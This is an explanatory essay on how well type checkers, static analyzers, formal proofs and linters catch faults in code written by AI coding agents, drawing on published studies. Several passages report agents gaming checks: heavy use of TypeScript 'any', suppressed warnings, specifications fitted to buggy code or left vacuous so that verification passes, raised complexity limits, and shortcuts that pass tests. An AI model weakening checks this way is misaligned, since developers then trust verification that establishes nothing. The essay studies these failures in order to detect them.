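Such faults are common in agents' work. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests and found 675 related to security. A few weaknesses recurred in those 675, including injection flaws and path traversal, in which a user supplies a file name that leads to a folder the user shouldn't be able to reach. Both fit the source-and-sink pattern well.

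A wrong business rule doesn't match the patterns a static analyzer looks for. If the shop allows refunds for 30 days and the agent writes 90, the types still match, no outside data reaches a dangerous place, and the analyzer has nothing to compare the 90 with. A query can also be fully protected against injection and still return the customers of every business instead of just one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) argues that vulnerabilities often come from flaws in the code's meaning that patterns only partly capture, yet even recent analyzers built with language models assume patterns can capture bugs well enough.

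Teams can write some of the missing rules themselves, such as one requiring every query on the customer table to select a single business. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarizes a study by Sahar Mehrpour and Thomas LaToza, who restated problems found in code reviews as rules. They concluded that static analysis might be able to detect up to three quarters of all bugs. That estimate applies only once somebody has written the rules, and in this study human reviewers had to notice the problems first.

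### How many real bugs the tools catch

Existing tools catch far fewer. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. JavaScript doesn't check types before a program runs, but Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow do. For each bug, the researchers took the code from just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines by hand, and ran both checkers. The annotations had to be consistent with a correct version of the program, because otherwise the researchers could have "caught" any bug by adding a wrong type. Their example of a detectable bug is a function that is meant to add two numbers but joins the number 3 and the text "0" into "30".

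Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. TypeScript 2.0, which added strict null checks, caught 22 bugs that the previous version missed.

Neither checker could detect 337 of the bugs. In 78% of these, the code failed to do what its specification required. These failures included wrong conditions and broader misunderstandings. The checkers also commonly missed text with the wrong content, such as an incorrect web address, because they generally don't distinguish one piece of text from another.

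The 15% probably understates the value of types. All the bugs had reached a public code base, often after testing and review, so the sample left out type errors that developers had caught while they worked. On the other hand, the researchers knew where each bug was when they added the annotations, so the figure applies to developers who annotate everything and fix every reported error.

Bogner and Merkel (2022), in another paper titled *To Type or Not to Type*, compared whole projects and found no such benefit. Bug fixes made up about 21% of commits (saved changes) in the average TypeScript project and 13% in the average JavaScript project. But teams may choose TypeScript for larger or more difficult projects, or label their bug fixes more carefully. The comparison doesn't refute the result for individual bugs, though it is a reason not to expect a typed project to have fewer bugs overall.

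In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three popular static analyzers on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. The tools gave 5,247 warnings. An automated filter kept only warnings that pointed to a line changed by the bug's fix or that disappeared after the fix, which left 153 candidates. Habib and Pradel then read these and found that the tools had detected 27 of the bugs, or less than 5%.

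Reading the warnings to check whether they described the actual bug greatly lowered the measured detection rate. An earlier study had counted a bug as found if a tool flagged any faulty line, and reported detection rates of 50% to 95%. But one of its tools flagged up to 57% of all lines, so it could flag a faulty line by coincidence. In one such case described by Habib and Pradel, a tool warned about a missing label on a function whose real fault was that it mishandled numbers outside a certain range.

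They also examined a random sample of 20 bugs that all three tools had missed. Fourteen were specific to the application, such as a forgotten special case, and matched none of the tools' patterns. The 5% isn't directly comparable with the 15% for JavaScript, because Java's type checker had already rejected many simple type errors before the code could run.

### Memory safety in Android

Types have been much more effective against one narrow class of faults, memory-safety errors. Google has been writing more of its Android operating system in Rust instead of C and C++, which leave memory safety largely to the programmer. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, and the yearly number later fell below 50 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these faults fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025.

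Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compares the rates of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust and in C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++.

The thousandfold difference is far too large to be explained by the small number of faults or the age of the code. The Rust rate is based on only one fault, but if such faults occur independently, its 95% confidence interval would extend up to about 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the older rate. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find faults in it.

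More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory faults. For example, Rust's ownership rules do not prevent an app from showing private data to the wrong user.

### Agents and their analyzers

Coding agents can run these tools as they work. Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* reports on 406,000 uses of static analyzers by agents in Kiro, Amazon's programming tool. The uses came from about 1.5 million conversations between Amazon employees and seven of Anthropic's Claude models from January to June 2026. The analyzers found an average of 3.01 errors per checked file for Sonnet 4 and 1.29 for the later Sonnet 4.6. The larger Opus models improved less steadily, averaging 1.74 errors for Opus 4.5, 1.21 for 4.6, 1.82 for 4.7 and 1.21 for 4.8. The most common error was an import of code that the analyzer couldn't find.

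These numbers describe work in progress, since the agents could still correct the errors. They also cover only files that an agent chose to check, and agents ran the analyzers in 3% to 22% of coding conversations, depending on the model. Kiro cites similar experiments in which requiring agents to resolve all errors before finishing cut the acceptance of incorrect code from about 90% to about 8%. Offering the tools without this requirement had a far smaller effect.

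A low error count can be misleading. With Opus 4.6, 26.7% of checked Java files had at least one error, compared with 8.6% for TypeScript and 1.6% for JavaScript. Kiro attributes the JavaScript figure to how little the analyzers can check in that language, not to better code.

Even where static analyzers are strong, a clean result doesn't cover most of what users care about. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that functional bugs, in which the code does the wrong thing, are the most common, and that static analysis alone can't fully address them. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) ran a static analyzer and the projects' own tests on model-written changes to open-source software. Two PhD students still had to read the changes, because some passed every test without making the requested fix.

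### Escape hatches

Most type checkers and analyzers let programmers switch them off for part of the code. A clean result then shows only that the rest of the code follows the rules.

The usual way to bypass type checking in TypeScript is a type called "any". The checker allows every operation on a value of this type and accepts it wherever another type is required. If the shop's refund code were in TypeScript, an agent could pass "null as any" to issue_refund in place of a permission, and the program would compile.

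Agents have used "any" more than people have. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript types. Agents added "any" 2.16 times per pull request on average, and people 0.24 times, though GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it. Agents also used more assertions that make the type checker assume a value has a certain type or isn't null. The data come from 2025 agents, and the averages don't adjust for the size of the changes or the difficulty of the tasks.

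Lee and colleagues' data are weak evidence that reviewers overlook agents' use of "any". Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests but only 25.3% of the people's, which surprised the researchers. However, projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the people's, so about 72% of the human pull requests had neither outcome. Among those with a decision, projects accepted about 91% of the human pull requests and 52% of the agents'.

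Rust lets programmers use operations that the compiler can't verify inside blocks marked "unsafe". Most of the compiler's other checks still apply there. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, including the code behind the one vulnerability. Vander Stoep argues that an operating system can't do without them, because it has to control hardware and call code in other languages. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so the guarantee for the whole program depends on people or agents writing those blocks correctly.

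Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, had many memory faults in its original language, Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, chose Rust because its compiler rejects faults such as use after free in safe code.

Some faults still got through the compiler. In one case, the new code gave a C library the address of memory that the library would need later, but Rust freed that memory immediately. The compiler missed this because it has no information about what a C library does with an address. A second instance of Claude, told to look for faults, caught the problem before the code was merged.

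According to *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026), the translation passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests but contained 13,365 unsafe blocks. Sumner had asked for a close translation of the Zig code and planned to reduce the number of unsafe blocks gradually. The agents' instructions did set some limits. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes a rule against using raw pointers (memory addresses the compiler doesn't track) just to silence Rust's ownership checks.

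Other tools let programmers suppress a warning by adding a comment. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,357 such suppressions in 46 Python projects. In the ten projects studied more closely, 50.8% of the suppressions no longer hid any warning. Leftover comments can later hide new warnings. The researchers traced 1,537 suppressions over time and identified 59 that may have unintentionally hidden at least 184 new warnings in total.

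A suppression can still be the right response to a false alarm. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is real, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning, preferably on a single line. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript code without changing what it does. They suppress errors they can't resolve that way, and mark the ones they judge to be real bugs for a person to review.

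Teams can also check for the escape hatches, such as unsafe blocks in Rust. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a system in which a language model translates C into Rust. The system adds a line to the top of each translated file that makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks, and the model tries again if the translation fails. A project that needs some unsafe code can instead fail the build whenever the number of unsafe blocks rises, until a person approves the new block.

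## Formal proofs and the question of what was proved

Type checkers and static analyzers give guarantees about every run of a program, but only for the kinds of fault their designers chose. A formal proof can give the same guarantee for nearly any condition a programmer can state exactly, such as that a refund never exceeds the price of the order. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do the checking by hand, but it takes so many steps that they generally use a computer.

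### Preconditions and postconditions

The specification of a function usually has two parts. A precondition is a condition on the input, and a postcondition is a condition on how the output relates to the input. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, give the standard definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A program meets its specification if the following holds for every input *x* and output *y*:

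> If pre(*x*) is true and the program returns *y* when given *x*, then post(*x*, *y*) is true.

For example, a function that averages a list might have the precondition that the list isn't empty. If other code passes it an empty list, any result satisfies the specification.

In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, programmers write preconditions after "requires" and postconditions after "ensures". Dafny's verifier turns the program and these clauses into logical formulas, then uses an automatic solver to look for a proof. The programmer often has to help, for instance by adding a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. Verus does the same for Rust. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, a person or an agent writes the proof, with automated tools filling in some of the steps, and a small program called the kernel checks the result.

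### Finding a proof and checking one

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether it meets a behavioral specification. But checking an existing proof is mechanical. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. The proof has finitely many steps, so the checker always finishes.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. A programming-contest problem describes a series of diamond-shaped patterns on a grid. The first is a single cell, and each later pattern adds every cell that shares a side with the one before. A correct program computes the number of cells in the *n*th pattern as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that builds up the count one pattern at a time, as the problem does, adding 4(*n*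 − 1) cells to reach the *n*th. The automatic verifier couldn't prove that the formula always matches this count, so it rejected the program.

The missing proof is short. For the first pattern, the formula gives 1, which is right. If the formula is right for pattern *n* − 1, that pattern has 2(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) + 1 cells. Adding 4(*n* − 1) gives 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, so the formula is also right for pattern *n*, and therefore for every pattern. The solver didn't find this proof, but a checker given the proof only has to confirm some algebra.

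An agent that can write proofs therefore removes much of the obstacle. It can search for a proof by any method, including guessing, because the checker will reject a wrong proof however convincing it looks. The agent also chooses which program to write, so it can avoid code whose correctness is hard to prove.

Some of the obstacle remains, because in any reliable proof system some correct programs have no proof. Otherwise, an algorithm could go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found a proof that the program met its specification or a proof that it didn't. Rice showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Failing to find a proof is also weak evidence of a fault, as the diamond example shows. But programmers usually have a reason to believe their code works, and an agent can often turn such a reason into a proof.

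The specification gap is a separate problem. In the diamond example, the proof assumes that each pattern adds 4(*n* − 1) cells. GPT-5.5 wrote that rule into the specification, and someone has to compare the rule with the original problem to know whether it is right.

### What a sorting function must do

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output is ordered. In Dafny, she could write:

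```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
```

The last line requires that no number in the output is larger than a later one. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition, and the proof is trivial. The same function passed the earlier test for order.

The missing requirement is that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same numbers in a possibly different order:

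```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. If the clause only required the same values to appear, the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both clauses, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, which for 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3.

The developer probably also wants the function to be fast. A function could return the right output by trying every possible order of the list until it found one that was sorted. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. Dafny normally requires a proof that a program finishes, but that requirement wouldn't rule out this function, which does finish eventually.

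If the developer adapts the function to sort customer orders by date, she may want orders from the same day to stay in their original sequence. Neither clause requires this property, which programmers call stability, but she could add it as another postcondition. She could also have the program count its comparisons and prove a limit on their number. A limit in seconds would be much harder to prove, because the time also depends on the machine.

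### Verified programs with no postcondition

Some programs pass verification with no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, ten times. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%.

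Of those 1,625 accepted programs, 1,539 (94.7%) had no "ensures" clause. Dafny had proved, for example, that these programs would finish and would never read past the end of a list, but not that they returned the right answer. On a stricter version of HumanEval's tests, 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed, so at least 355 verified programs failed.

The 94.7% figure is poor evidence that models avoid writing postconditions. The original system's prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word, gave the model an example to imitate that had no postcondition. The example listed expected results instead, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the verifier's acceptance rate and do not fault the system itself. The share without postconditions was also about 90% on two other benchmarks, but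 those runs used the same prompt and model.

They also propose a quick check, which their own system applies to every proof. It requires at least one postcondition to refer to a condition defined in a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed. But the check tests the form of the specification, so it rejects a good postcondition written directly in the program and accepts a reference to a condition that is always true. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the condition named "MaxCorrect" requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both the verifier and the check.

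On two sets of Rust problems, every part of 2,625 programs from their system passed both checks, but 353 of the programs (about 13%) failed hidden tests. A poor specification is one likely cause, though errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also explain the failures.

A precondition can make a proof empty too. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one in their tests. But its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle, so the postcondition never applied and any program would meet the specification on those inputs. They wrote it to test their measurements, so it isn't evidence of how often models make this mistake.

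Reference specifications in benchmarks can also be wrong. Nair and colleagues describe one from CLEVER, a set of programming tasks in Lean, for computing the area of a triangle. It should require the area to be zero if the base is zero, and otherwise require twice the area divided by the base to equal the height. Because of how the brackets group the conditions, the whole rule applies only when the base is zero. A program could therefore return 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3 and still meet the specification.

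### Specifications fitted to faulty code

An agent that writes a specification after the code may simply describe what the code does. If an agent has written 90 days instead of 30 into the shop's refund code, it can add the postcondition "the program accepts a refund request if and only if at most 90 days have passed" and prove that the code satisfies it.

Wang and colleagues measured how often models do this. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received each problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for a verifier to check. A faulty program should fail verification against a specification that matches the problem.

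The models produced a faithful specification for 24% to 26% of the faulty programs. Wang and colleagues judged faithfulness mainly by running each specification on test cases. They couldn't classify some of the more complicated specifications, so the true share may be higher. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the results.

The verifier accepted a faulty program in 185 cases, about 7% of all attempts on faulty programs. In 74 of these, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, the faulty code had led the model to specify the wrong behavior. False rejects were far more common. When the models received both the problem and a correct program, the verifier accepted only 18% of the results, because the specifications were often invalid or too hard to prove automatically.

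Showing the models only the code raised the acceptance rate for correct programs to 23%. In the diamond example, GPT-5.5 then copied the program's formula into the postcondition, and the verifier proved it immediately. The formula was right, but a model could copy a wrong one just as easily.

Feedback from the verifier can make this problem worse. Wang and colleagues had the models reason about the problem before seeing the code, then revise their specifications over several rounds. For faulty programs, the revisions raised the three models' total number of faithful specifications from 680 to 799, but GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251. Its results peaked after one round and then declined. When the code is wrong, verification should fail, and a model that treats the failure as an error to fix may change the specification to fit the bug.

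### Testing the specification

Teams can look for such mistakes by testing the specification itself. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system that links each part of a specification to a requirement. A model first splits the request into small requirements. For a function that finds the most frequent item in a list, these might be that the list isn't empty, that no item appears more often than the result, and that a certain rule settles ties. The model then writes tests for each requirement, including wrong outputs that the specification should reject.

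If the specification accepts either answer for the list 1, 2, where both items appear once, it fails a test linked to the rule about ties. The model can then rewrite only the clause about ties. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to invent new cases that break the specification. With Claude Opus 4.5, this process raised the score on VERINA, a benchmark of Lean tasks, from 59.0% to 86.6%. Without that last step, the score was 81.0%.

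VeriSpecGen gets the expected answers for its tests by running a reference program, which in these experiments was written by a model. If that program breaks ties in a way the user doesn't want, the tests will push the specification toward the same mistake. If the model overlooks a requirement when it splits up the request, that requirement will have no clause to trace and probably no test.

Another way to test a postcondition is to turn it into a small program and run it on correct and incorrect outputs. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check and others to 1,316 programs from their system that had passed both verification and hidden tests, and 535 (41%) passed every check. Many of the others may well be correct, but their proofs are weaker evidence of that than the word "verified" suggests.

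Teams can also test a specification with wrong programs, much as mutation testing checks tests. They introduce a small error into the code and see whether an agent can still prove that the code meets the specification. The function that returns an empty list would expose the weakness of the first sorting specification. Another altered program might reverse the sequence of orders from the same day. The specification should reject that program only if the developer wants a stable sort, which she may not have considered before seeing the example.

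*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) takes the developer's conversation with an agent as the evidence of what she wanted. The system turns the conversation and the resulting code into a plain-language specification. A second agent rebuilds the change from the specification alone, and the system compares the two versions using tests and the judgments of language models. On 72 coding tasks at Meta, the rebuilt versions averaged 5.06 out of 6, rising to 5.74 after the system revised the specifications.

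In one example, the developer's summary of a change scored 0.5. Among other omissions, it didn't mention that the program must count failed reads separately from failed deletions. The longer specification included this rule, and the version built from it scored 6. Such a score is good evidence that a specification contains enough detail to reproduce the code, but the specification may also reproduce any bug the developer accepted without noticing.

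### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians sometimes agree on an exact statement long before anyone can prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

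On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two short files contain everything the proof is meant to establish. On November 21, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

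People could check the proof without understanding the argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes.

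Using several checkers guards against faults in Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such results, mentions an earlier bug that made Lean's kernel unsound. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

A Lean file can also assume what it was supposed to prove by introducing a new axiom, much like using an escape hatch in a type checker. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, searched the code for unproved assumptions and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

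These checks are persuasive because the statement is short, widely understood and older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. In other AI-written mathematics, the formal statement doesn't always match the claim so clearly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's guide, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily be misled.

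Most software requests are even further from having an agreed statement. To prove that the customer export is correct, someone would have to define "total purchases", the layout of the database and the rules of the spreadsheet format, and the proof would hold only if the real database matched its description. A specification covering all this could be almost as long as the program and leave as much room for mistakes.

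The checks on the Riemann hypothesis also don't test whether people can read the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to examine their meaning again, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed the new proof the next day. Sernau's group also released an edition about four times as long that was intended to be more readable. Lean accepts all three versions.

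Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released the code without an ordinary paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove.

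## Linters and structural rules: how much of a design can be written as checks

A proof needs an exact statement of what a program must do, but many design decisions concern how the code is arranged. A team might decide that only one folder may contain database queries, or that all code must report errors through the same logging function. Code that breaks such a rule may still pass every test and work the same for users. A simple program can often check these rules exactly, because they concern the code's text and Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behavior.

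*What to Fix?* (2017), a paper about design rules in automated tools, traces this kind of checking to lint, a 1979 tool that warned about C code that was legal but wasteful or error-prone. Later linters added rules about design, such as rules that check whether a program follows its chosen architecture.

### Syntax trees and import graphs

A linter first parses the code into a syntax tree, which records the code's structure. In JavaScript, the line `console.log(total)` prints a total to the console. Its tree has a node for the function call, with one branch for the function `log`, which belongs to `console`, and another for the value `total`. A rule against console output matches every call whose function belongs to `console`. A plain text search would also flag a comment that mentioned `console.log`, but the tree separates comments from calls. The rule can still miss a call if the programmer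 has stored the console under another name.

Structural rules often depend on how files use one another. A tool reads the import statements in every file and builds a graph, with an arrow from each file to each file it imports. A dependency rule then forbids certain arrows.

Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) gives an example from a web application that shows community managers how active their chat groups are. The application's "clients" fetch data from outside systems such as Google Chat. Its "services" call the clients and combine the results. Böckeler wanted the clients to know nothing about the services, and wrote a rule that in simplified form is:

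```
from:    server/clients/    (except its tests)
to:      server/services/
result:  error
```

If an agent makes a client import a service, the graph gains a forbidden arrow and the check fails. The check catches direct imports almost perfectly, but the rule is meant to prevent more than that. A client could reach a service through a file in a third folder, which the rule would allow. An agent could also copy the service's code into the client, which would satisfy the rule but leave two versions to maintain.

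### Böckeler's experiment

Böckeler had agents, mostly using Claude Sonnet, rebuild the application from scratch. She gave them almost no written advice on code quality because she wanted to see how much they could achieve with feedback from checks alone.

Böckeler added the dependency rules about halfway through, when the folders had become somewhat disorganized. The rules helped the agents tidy up. After that, the agents broke them a handful of times and corrected themselves when the check failed. Each error message explained the whole system of layers as well as the broken rule. At first, an agent could put code in a new folder that no rule covered. Böckeler closed this gap by requiring every new file to be in one of the existing folders.

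She found the linter's limits on size and complexity the most useful of its rules. They covered the length of files and functions, the number of parameters per function, and cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. The default settings included none of these limits.

The agents could raise a limit slightly if they judged that restructuring the code was unnecessary or impossible, and the rule would then fail again if the code got worse. The complexity limit was the only one they raised often, although they suggested good ways to simplify the code when Böckeler pressed them. She later found that only this rule lacked a custom error message, so the agents had no instruction to raise the limit only as a last resort. This is a single observation, but it suggests that the wording of an error message can determine whether an agent fixes the code or raises the limit.

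The length limits led the agents to break up long functions, often usefully. In the web page code, though, the agents produced chains of ever smaller components that passed long lists of values to one another. Every component met the limit, but a developer who needed one more value at the end of a chain might have to edit every component along it. Limiting the number of values wouldn't necessarily help, since an agent could bundle unrelated values into one object.

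Böckeler also tried measuring coupling, the extent to which files depend on one another. An agent wrote a tool that counted the imports and calls into and out of each file, and Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted the counts. The model reported that one of the biggest problems was a "factory", a file that creates and connects the application's components. Böckeler had added the factory for that purpose. The model also criticized a data format shared by the web pages and the server, which is a common way to keep the two consistent. Both files had many connections because of their roles, and the counts didn't distinguish them from files that had taken on too much.

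She then gave the same model a set of prompts for reviewing modularity, written by Vlad Khononov, and had it read the code itself. This time it recognized that the factory and the shared format were deliberate. It also found several real problems:

- Three files that handled requests were almost identical, so a change to error handling would have to be made in all three.
- Two pages shared the code that requested data from the server, but an agent had written a new version for the third page.
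- The application passed the chat group and date range separately through every level. An earlier change to how users chose dates had affected more than 40 files.
- The factory contained login code that switched to mock data when the user wasn't logged in. A developer adding a new page could easily overlook it there.

A second run found a problem that the first had missed, which a deterministic checker would not do on unchanged code.

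The experiment involved one application and one developer's judgment of the results. The two reviews used different prompts and gave the model different material to read, so the comparison doesn't establish why the second did better. But the problems the second review found are specific, and a team could turn some of them into rules. For instance, once Böckeler had decided that every page should request data through the same function, a linter could reject any page that did it another way. Nobody had made that decision before the review, so there was no such rule for a linter to enforce.

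### Searching for a known shortcut

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, wrote checks of this kind in advance. They built 21 small C++ projects, each with a task that a model could complete by using the project's existing structure or by taking a shortcut. Hidden tests examined the program's behavior, and a hidden structural check looked for the shortcut. They ran 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models once on each task, 11 working as agents and 12 answering directly.

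Of the 483 outcomes, 175 (36.2%) passed both the tests and the structural check, and 64 (13.3%) passed only the tests. So about 27% of the solutions that passed the tests had a structural fault by the paper's definition. The exact share is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by project adds up to only 32 outcomes that passed only the tests, not 64. The two best configurations passed 12 of the 21 tasks. Tasks about limiting dependencies were the hardest, with two successes in 46 attempts.

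The agents could only read files and could not compile their code, which probably contributed to the 8.7% of outcomes that failed to build. Newer models have also replaced those in the study. The pass rates are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the projects are still useful examples of what a structural check can detect.

In Case 021, a program already lets users filter records. Its code interprets each field, validates numbers and reports errors. The task is to accept filters typed as a line of text, such as "status=open, priority=3". A good solution splits the text into parts and passes them to the existing code. The shortcut is to write a second parser with its own validation, so any later change to the rules has to be made twice. Both solutions can behave identically, and the task description doesn't mention reuse.

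The structural check is a script that searches the text of the solution. It reports a failure if it finds either of two C++ functions: std::stoi, which converts text to a whole number, or std::isdigit, which tests whether a character is a digit. The existing code already handles numbers, so the new code shouldn't need either one. The script also rejects a solution that contains the name ParseInlineFilter, at least one of the project's field names and at least two of its error labels, because that combination suggests a copy of the validation code.

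This check could accept a duplicate parser and reject a shared one. If an agent wrote a duplicate parser named ReadFilterText that used std::from_chars, another standard function for reading numbers, the searches described here would accept it. Another agent might move the existing number parser into a new file that both kinds of filter use, which is arguably the best design. The check could reject this because std::stoi would then appear in a file where the check doesn't expect it.

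None of the 23 configurations passed Case 021. According to the breakdown by project, none failed only the structural check, so the searches may never have decided the result.

Zhu and colleagues tested each structural check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, and revised it until it separated them reliably. They describe the text searches as signals that work only in a project designed around them. In an ordinary project, finding std::stoi is not evidence of a fault. To write a similar check, a developer would need to know where a duplicate was likely to appear and what it would look like, and a developer who knew that could more easily tell the agent which existing code to use.

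Some of the other checks enforce debatable decisions. One task is to write a function that adds two numbers and works for four numeric types. Seventeen of the 23 configurations wrote a separate version for each type and passed the tests. The structural check requires a single general version, called a template, because otherwise every further type would need another copy. But a simple template would also accept two pieces of text and join them, which the four separate functions would not. A reviewer who expected no further types could reasonably prefer the four short functions.

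Another check looks for a new type with a name like SortView or IHitSorting. It might reject a sound design that uses a different name, much as some SWE-bench tests rejected working programs that had no function called get_annotation.

### Constraints from real code reviews

Yu and colleagues collected design constraints from code reviews in six open-source projects to find out which ones developers apply in practice. Language models extracted the constraints from reviewers' discussions and matched them to issues (bug reports and feature requests) from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Human annotators then kept 1,787 of the 2,458 matches. The resulting benchmark, SWE-Shield, has 495 issues. It leaves out simple style rules, which include many of the constraints that linters handle best.

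Three language models vote on whether each patch satisfies a constraint, violates it, or makes no changes that the constraint covers. A patch counts as satisfying the design only if it satisfies every constraint that applies.

| Source of the issues | Agents tested | Passed the tests | Satisfied the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 70% to 77% | 33% to 43% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 4 | 13% to 43% | 39% to 50% |

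Whether a patch passed the tests barely predicted whether it satisfied the design. For the agent with the highest pass rate, 45% of the patches that passed the tests satisfied the design, compared with 36% of those that failed. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). V was at most 0.12 for every agent, and none of the associations was statistically significant at the 5% level.

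The true association may be somewhat stronger, because random errors in the models' verdicts would make it look weaker. The verdicts agreed with those of human experts on 80.8% of a sample of 318 patches. A later section discusses how reliable such model judges are. It is also unclear how well human developers would score. Yu and colleagues found that some patches the projects' own developers had accepted didn't fully follow the constraints either, so a violation doesn't always mean that a project would reject the patch.

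Giving the agents the relevant constraints and having them revise their patches helped only a little. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Test pass rates fell for every model except GPT-5.

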